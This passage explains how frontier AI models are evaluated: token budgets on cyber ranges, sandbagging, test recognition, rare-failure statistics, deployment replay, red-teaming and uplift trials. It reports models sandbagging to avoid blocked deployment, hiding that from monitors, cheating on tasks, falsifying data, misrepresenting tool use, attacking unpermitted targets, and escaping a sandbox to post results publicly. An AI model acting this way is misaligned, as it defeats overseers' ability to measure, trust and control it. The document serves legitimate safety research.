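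AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title, with their safeguards off, succeeded in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 50 million tokens would have made at least half of its successful runs fail. The range was somewhat easier than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

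### Why long tasks run out of tokens first

A fixed budget affects long tasks most. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. The relationship is roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*k*, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1

so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from spending more to get a better result on the same task. A large software project takes many tokens because the agent at least has to write out the code.

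A token limit works like a deadline. If The Last Ones takes 20 expert hours and 30 million tokens, each expert hour corresponds to 1.5 million tokens, so a limit of 2.5 million is like stopping the expert after an hour and 40 minutes. Individual tasks can differ greatly from this rate, though. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow cyber tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens each.

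The limit also lowers a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the most advanced models' horizon on narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14, at an 80% success rate. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest of these tasks took 12 hours when AISI described them earlier in 2026.

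Progress also looks faster with the larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would double every 2.9 months if the trend were 60% steeper. AISI still kept the 2.5-million limit for its long-running series to compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon for them.

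The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from extra tokens. To see how this can happen, suppose an older agent has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step and a newer one has a 0.5% chance. Over 10 steps, they succeed 82% and 95% of the time. Over 100 steps, those rates fall to 13% and 61%, so a test that stops early hides most of the difference. More tokens would do little for the older agent, which has usually made a fatal mistake long before the end.

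McFadyen and colleagues looked for the source of the gains task by task, using the five main benchmarks and AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. Newer models could solve more tasks in all six sets of tasks and solved them more consistently in every set except HealthBench, but they needed fewer tokens per solution in only four. According to AISI, newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

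### When a larger budget adds little

Larger token budgets do not always improve results. METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens per task instead of 8 million, and its time horizon on software tasks barely changed. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. One possible reason is that a model can run its code to find errors but has no similar way to check its medical advice. The models may also have lacked medical knowledge, or the scaffold or grading may have limited their scores. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

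Scores from attempts with feedback apply only where something can check the answer, as with an exploit or a formal proof, and someone who asks for an expert opinion usually has nobody to check it. Even the scoring without feedback is lenient, because it counts a task as solved if any of the agent's answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores on SWE-bench Pro did not fall.

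A score is a lower bound on ability only if the successes are genuine. AISI has checked models for cheating, which means exploiting the task or its environment instead of using the skill being tested. Every model it checked tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably report it when asked. A longer run gives an agent more chances to find a shortcut, so testers should examine how it achieved its late successes.

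### What large budgets cost

Single runs are still fairly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. But at that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, and longer tasks cost far more. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, agents must recreate existing programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt for its current rankings, whereas many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1–10 per task. One MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and took 19 days, which is longer than testers often have before a release.

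Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $2 each produce one success, ten at $6 produce five, and ten at $15 produce six. The costs per success are $20, $12 and $25. The middle budget has the lowest, but a tester who stops there misses the sixth success. That matters for a dangerous capability, because an attacker with plenty of money may not care about the cost per success.

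Prices also vary widely and can fall. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far as the others. An amateur may later be able to afford an amount of computing that only a well-funded attacker can afford at the time of a test.

AISI is working on ways to predict results at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones. This should be easiest where the score rises steadily with each doubling of the budget, as it did on AISI's cyber tasks. But in the invented benchmark of three tasks, nothing in the results up to 20 million tokens would indicate that the model can solve the third.

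## Deliberate underperformance and models that recognise a test

Better tools and larger budgets do not help if a model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Van der Weij and colleagues introduced the term to AI research in 2024. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes their experiment, in which they told a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might give away dangerous information. The model did so, but answered correctly under control instructions. In a later experiment, a model underperformed without being told to. Its instructions gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and added that its developer would not deploy it if it got more than half its answers right. It scored lower than it did without the statement about deployment, and wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform.

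OpenAI's model o3 sometimes did the same without an assigned goal. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the released o3 underperformed in 10.8% of samples when it learned that a high score would block its deployment. The rate was 1.7% late in capability training, before any safety training.

Sandbagging can also start by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives the example of training that is meant to erase a dangerous skill but only hides it. Training against refusals can likewise stop a model from refusing openly but leave it doing the task badly. A dishonest developer could also deliberately train a model to underperform on safety tests.

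### Four explanations for one low score

Suppose a model correctly answers 30 of 100 hard questions about laboratory work. There are several possible explanations for the other 70, each with different predictions: the model may not know the answers, it may have refused to give them, it may have been sandbagging, or the tester's prompt or tools may have been poor.

| Explanation | What would point to it | What could mislead the tester |
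|---|---|---|
| Inability | The score stays near 30 with any prompt, tool or budget, and rises only slowly over many training examples | Hidden ability that the tester's methods fail to reach |
| Refusal | Many of the failed answers decline the question | A refusal in the form of a vague or partial answer |
| Weak elicitation | A better prompt, tool or budget raises the score, whatever the model believes a high score will lead to | A prompt that happens to stop a model from sandbagging |
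| Sandbagging | The score changes with the stated consequences of doing well, while the questions and tools stay the same | A model that sandbags whatever the tester tells it |

Refusals are the easiest failures to separate out. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong review of that model's safety documentation, quotes OpenAI's method for biology tests. The company counts refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper figure for what the model could do. If 25 of the 70 failures in the example were refusals, the adjusted score would be 55. A model that refuses more often therefore gets a higher adjusted score, and the review suggests that this may explain the few large gains Astra made on these tests.

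Weak elicitation and sandbagging are harder to tell apart, because a single good demonstration can raise the score in both cases. Testers can instead vary the stakes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran their o3 test in two versions, one in which a score above a threshold would block deployment and one in which a score below it would. During training, the model reasoned increasingly about being in a test, but only in the version that gave it a reason to do badly. If the model in the example answered 60 questions correctly in one version and 30 in the other, the tester would know that it had deliberately underperformed. Equal scores would not rule out sandbagging, since the model might treat both statements about deployment as false.

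### An auditing game with five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports a contest that AISI ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI to find out whether testers can detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people trained five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

Two of the five models were sandbaggers. The red team had password-locked them so that it could prove they had the abilities they were hiding. Cedar underperformed on almost everything, including reasoning, programming and science questions, while Oak did so only on capture-the-flag tasks. The other three models were benign, but two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple switched languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a small model padded with layers that did nothing,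 to make it look much larger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected Oak, but it also estimated a more than 90% chance that each benign model was sandbagging, and it said that only Cedar should be deployed.

Most of these errors came from prompting. The blue team tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising jumps in the scores. Random prompts sometimes helped benign models as much as serious prompts did, and some benign models typically gained more than Cedar. Reading transcripts did not help much either. The team's AI agent flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was almost exactly half. The team also mistook Yew's inability for sandbagging because it expected more from a model of that apparent size.

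The best tool in this phase was a set of probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes flagged Cedar on many of the tests. But Baobab's harmless habits also triggered them, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on their results.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each test, it repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus, solving a task. Cedar's scores rose at least to the level that the password unlocked, and the team identified it correctly. The team also dropped its suspicion of Maple. But it classified only two of the five models correctly, because it ran out of time to train Oak on capture-the-flag tasks and withdrew its earlier, correct judgement of Oak.

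After the game, the researchers ran the missing experiment. One demonstration raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the gain from the demonstration was too high an estimate of how much Oak had been underperforming.

Benign models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, and a small model that the team knew from the start was benign gained 10 points on reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, most models reached almost 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the demonstration contained a winning sequence of moves. A jump in score after one demonstration therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

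Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. A tester who only wants to know the model's best performance can train it on a demonstration and use the higher score, whatever caused the lower one. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one kind of problem unlocked performance on others. But the demonstration has to come from the same test, because training on other tasks worked for Cedar and did nothing for Oak. Training the models not to refuse didn't help with either.

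### Sandbagging that nobody trained

The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so both did it automatically. A model that begins to sandbag on its own may first have to work out when and how to do it. If it did this in its written reasoning, a monitor could catch it more easily. But such a model might also be harder to correct. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* raises the possibility that it would perform well wherever it recognised training and keep underperforming elsewhere.

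A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to whether it is underperforming on purpose. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra sandbagged when testers told it to, and monitors built to catch sandbagging did not detect it. OpenAI adds that a monitor with access only to a model's actions would struggle to tell deliberate failure from a lack of skill. These tests show that Astra can hide underperformance on request, but not how often it would do so unasked.

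The training method also has practical limits. Claude Opus wrote the demonstrations for much weaker models, but a developer testing the world's strongest model has no stronger one to copy from. The developer would need demonstrations from human experts or from the model's own successes. For open-ended research, perhaps nobody can write a correct demonstration. The game covered only tasks with clear right answers. It also had only one blue team and two sandbaggers built from the same original model, so its results can't be used to estimate how often testers would succeed in general.

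### How recognising a test changes the result

Test recognition is a model's awareness, or belief, that it is being tested. The belief can be wrong. In 2026, some models mistook the real internet for a simulation. In an experiment described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half of them from tests, and asked where each came from. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. All nine models labelled too many transcripts as tests, though the question itself may have prompted some of these answers.

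Recognising a test can distort a model's result even when the model is not deliberately underperforming. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of six models that ran into a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, while working. The models passed if they respected the barrier rather than looking for a way around it. Hsu and Arnesen compared the test results with similar situations in anonymised records of real use. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

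In 57.0–83.7% of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real cases. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. They respected the barrier in 61.3% of runs when they guessed correctly, but in 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their surroundings. Presumably they mistook the warning for one of those instructions and tried to do the right thing by ignoring it. Hsu and Arnesen matched test and real cases only approximately, and the situations that invited the wrong guess may also have been harder.

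Recognising a test can also make a model look better. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, usually behaved unusually well once it noticed it was being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the company suspected that noticing a test reminded the model of its ethical principles, and saw no sign of intent to deceive. Whatever the cause, the low rates of deception were still hard to interpret.

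A similar effect could lower a capability score. On OpenAI's hardest exploit-writing tasks, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was impossible by design. A model that wrongly decides a task is impossible may give up on one it could have solved.

Developers do not have to teach models to think this way. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight outside the scenario. During o3's capability training, the share of runs containing a statement that the model was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that training included no such tests.

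### Measurements from 2026

Most published figures come from a second model that searches the first model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test.

| Model | Setting | Runs with such remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Various models | Real coding work inside OpenAI | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulation of that work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation of that work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests, second-highest reasoning effort | 27.7% |
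| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests, second-highest reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests, highest reasoning effort | 50.6% |

For the simulation, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, let the new model continue from there, and used another model to imitate the tools' responses. A judge model then saw the original and simulated versions of a task and had to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, used six environments designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. The gap between 9.6% and 41.1% suggests that realistic tasks are harder to recognise as tests, but the two groups used different tasks and may have counted differently.

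These figures probably understate how often models recognise tests. Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models did, so it may notice more tests than it mentions. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic concedes the same about its own models, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In one test of o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in capability training to 2.7% at release, while falsified records fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet say whether o3 had become more honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

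The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

Astra's biology results were also puzzling. Its scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High threshold and rose slightly overall on those for the Critical threshold. The outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements. Another tester, SecureBio, found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz believes that Astra recognised the tests and was less likely to do well as a result, which amounts to sandbagging whether or not it was deliberate. That explanation fits the scores, but differences between the testers' questions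 or a change in how often the model refused could also account for them. Training the model on a few demonstrations and repeating OpenAI's tests would show whether it was capable of higher scores.

### Whether a recognised test is still informative

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. In one test, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model recognised so many tests and the time was so short. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* goes further, arguing that Astra could pass many of the published safety tests without being aligned. Its first example is the exploit-writing test in which Astra never attacked the forbidden infrastructure.

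This objection is much stronger against tests of propensity than against tests of capability. A model that recognises a capability test can fail on purpose, but it cannot fake a working exploit. If it fails, testers can train it on a demonstration and see whether the score rises. They cannot do the same for propensity, because training a model on examples of good behaviour changes what they want to measure.

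Tests of propensity therefore depend on realism, and a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. In AISI's simulated security exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets it had no permission to touch, and it often considered that the setting might be a simulation. AISI could not yet tell whether Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised the simulation, in which case the result would exaggerate the danger in real use.

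Comparisons between models carry over to real use better than the measured rates do. OpenAI reports that models that did better in Hsu and Arnesen's test also tended to do better in real use. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the test's barriers in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The study is a reason to believe that Astra respects barriers more often than Sol, but not that either percentage applies outside the test.

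Testers can also set aside the runs in which a model mentions a test. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs, all among the 500 in which it doesn't mention a test, its overall rate is 1%, but 2% is the better guess for real use. When OpenAI did this with its simulated coding tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer serious incidents than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Astra's advantage therefore did not come from the runs in which it said it had noticed a test, though it may have noticed other tests without saying so.

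Because a model can recognise a test without saying so, Anthropic identified and suppressed activity inside Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

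## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of tests

A test can miss a rare failure even if the model behaves exactly as it would in real use. The third premise of the argument for release, that the test covered the volume of use after release, depends on what a limited number of tests without failures can prove.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses and a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

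(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
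| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, it may also have no failures in 10 million similar runs, but the tests can't rule out 3,000. OpenAI reports an unusually large test by Apollo Research, in which GPT-6 Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm that false data would do. Even this result is compatible with about 1,500 falsifications in 10 million similar runs.

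### Repeated attempts

If an attempt has a chance *p* of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 2% of producing the forbidden answer, the chance of getting it at least once is about 10% in 5 attempts and 98% in 200. So a tester who tries each request five times will usually miss an answer that a user who asks 200 times will almost certainly get.

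Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. They used no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

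### How the assumptions break

Both formulas assume independent trials. Suppose the 10,000 clean tests were 100 scenarios run 100 times each, and a scenario either always causes the failure or never does. The repeats then add no information, so the tester has only 100 independent trials and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

The formula for repeated attempts can mislead in the same way. If half of all requests have a 4% chance of a harmful answer and the other half have none, the average is still 2%. But trying a randomly chosen request 200 times will produce at least one harmful answer only about half the time, because repeating a safe request never produces one. An attacker who learns from each refusal, however, will do better than the formula predicts.

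The tests must also be a representative sample of real use, because small differences in wording can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering harmfully was slightly less than one in a million when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the riskiest rewording of that request. In one of AISI's simulated security exercises, according to OpenAI, Astra took malicious actions outside its permitted targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

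A failure may also depend on something that no test contains. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers in 2026 would not see it fail, however many tests they ran, unless they faked the date. Hilton therefore sees more promise in methods that examine a model's internal workings, though the team's experiments used only models of one to four layers.

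### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A test with no failures can still help estimate the risk of failure, because some requests come closer to causing one than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability that each request will produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it never did so in the test. The paper then uses the highest probabilities in a small sample of requests to forecast the highest in a much larger one.

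Let *Q*(*n*) be the level of risk that one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods. It assumes that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*b*)

where *C* and *b* are constants fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the sample. Each tenfold increase in *n* then shrinks −log *Q* by the same factor. For example, suppose that one request in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be about 2.7 for one request in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000, which means failure probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer could thus see a serious risk coming without having observed a single failure.

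To forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, the researchers gave each request its own probability in the repeated-attempts formula:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

This total can be high even when no single request is very risky.

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000, for two released Claude models and the base models underneath them. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts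 must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. In a safety test, forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample.

The whole forecast depends on ten data points, so an unusual sample can make it inaccurate. The researchers also mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest request would have a failure probability above 50%.

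Angell and colleagues have since made it cheaper to measure the probability of any harmful answer. They alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and multiply each harmful answer by

(its probability from the real model) / (its probability from the unsafe version)

If 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 2,000 times less likely from the real model, the real model's rate of harmful answers is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of producing at least one. Angell and colleagues can estimate rates of this size from 500 samples. Pernice and Aranguri report a 30-fold saving on another small model by blending it with a less safety-trained version, which developers usually already have.

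Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), but only for controlled events on two small models. A related method searches for inputs that trigger a failure. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), it often finds no such inputs for the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

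### Replaying past conversations

These forecasts need a sample of requests that resembles real use, and a developer can take one from its previous model's conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying information and deletes the old model's last answer. The new model writes a replacement, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about the use of tools. After release, the same grader checks real conversations so the company can compare the forecast with the outcome.

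OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Models also had difficulty telling the replayed conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

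Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7.

Replay did less well against a simple forecast for GPT-5.4, that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. It was also more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which cases those will be. The team registered forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

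The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but it rose to 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay system and the live product. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering could therefore remove much of the error.

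*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested the method on about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, because outside testers can't see private ones. The forecasts for recent models were within a factor of about three on average. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, which the old conversations rarely include.

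Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and websites that may have changed. If testers let an unreleased agent act on live systems, it could cause the harm they want to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools, as in its simulation of coding work for Astra. In an earlier trial on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees, a judge model at first mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only services.

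In the Astra simulation, a monitor flagged 34 of the model's 54,218 runs for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. The difference is too large to be chance, but Astra's rate of 0.063% is uncertain by about a third in either direction because it rests on only 34 cases. The monitor flagged no runs at the highest level, which covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, such actions could occur in up to one in 18,000 similar tasks.

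### New uses, adapting users and long runs

OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure slightly rarer than that could still happen about 5,000 times in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. OpenAI has since introduced LASER, a tool that picks out conversations worth evaluating.

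Neither approach helps if a new model can do things nobody asked of the old one, because past conversations can't show how people will use a new tool or ability. Jones and colleagues likewise assumed that requests after release would come from the same source as those in the test, and did not examine what happens when the requests change.

Users also adapt to a model. The simulated attackers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues did not respond to the model's answers, whereas a real attacker can change tactics after each refusal and publish whatever works. Thousands of people may then send the same successful request, making a rare failure common. Replay regenerates only one answer in each conversation, so it can't show how the user would react to the new answer. In early experiments with ordinary conversations, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but most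 of those users were not trying to break the model.

Rare failures are hard to estimate for long agent runs because testers can afford so few runs. Epoch AI spent $2,600 on one long programming run. At that price, 300 runs without a failure would cost $780,000 and still be consistent with a failure rate of 1%. Yang and colleagues explain that sampling from an unsafe version of the model is also less reliable for long outputs, because correcting for the difference between the two models means multiplying one probability ratio for every token. Ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, so a few outputs can dominate the estimate.

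Some failures appear only after a model has been running for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work by itself for long periods, that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. A test that stopped after half an hour would not have revealed this failure. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of single actions.

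## How stress tests are built and how they inform release

Replaying past conversations shows how a model behaves in ordinary use. In a stress test, testers instead try to find the worst thing a model will do, or the most dangerous thing it can do.

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks so that people can compare the scores. Stress testers change the task in response to what the model does. They usually find an example, such as a working exploit or a falsified record, but often can't tell how common it is. An audit covers the developer as well as the model. The auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the results support its conclusions. A company with a dangerous model can pass an audit if it tested the model properly and reported what it found.

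### Red-teaming by experts

In red-teaming, people act as attackers. A developer might ask virologists to get as much help as they can from the model towards making a weapon, without building anything. An expert can follow up on a vague answer, notice an error that would ruin the work, and tell whether the model has added anything to what is in a textbook. The result is often a judgement without a score. For example, two specialists thought GPT-6.2 Astra was weak at coming up with biological threats.

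Other red teams attack a model's safeguards, and their successes are easier to count. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One test used prompt injections, which hide malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Within 15 attacks, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

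A red team's result depends on the attackers' skill and patience. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a short exercise makes them look stronger than they are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a goal that would help. The company wants its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report.

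### Trials with and without the model

Red-teaming shows what an expert can get out of a model, but much of the worry about biological weapons concerns novices. A human-uplift trial measures how much the model helps novices. Researchers randomly assign untrained volunteers to two groups and give everyone a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates.

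*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices. The laboratory tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. Of the participants with language models, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant.

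Those percentages are based on nine people succeeding in total, too few to rule out a substantial effect. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. The models also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

Trials can also overstate risk. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a malicious person would have to find alone. The Forum also considers trials too expensive to repeat for every model. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to similar models, but this works badly when each new model is much stronger than the last.

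To turn uplift into an estimate of risk, researchers need to know how many people will try. If *N* people a year attempt an attack, and the model raises each one's chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the expected number of additional successes a year is

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

If there are 500 attempts a year, a rise in the probability of success from 0.1% to 0.3% would mean one additional successful attack a year. A trial can help estimate the two probabilities but not *N*, the number of attempts, so the final figure depends on expert judgement even when the trial is very good.

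### Training a model for the harmful task

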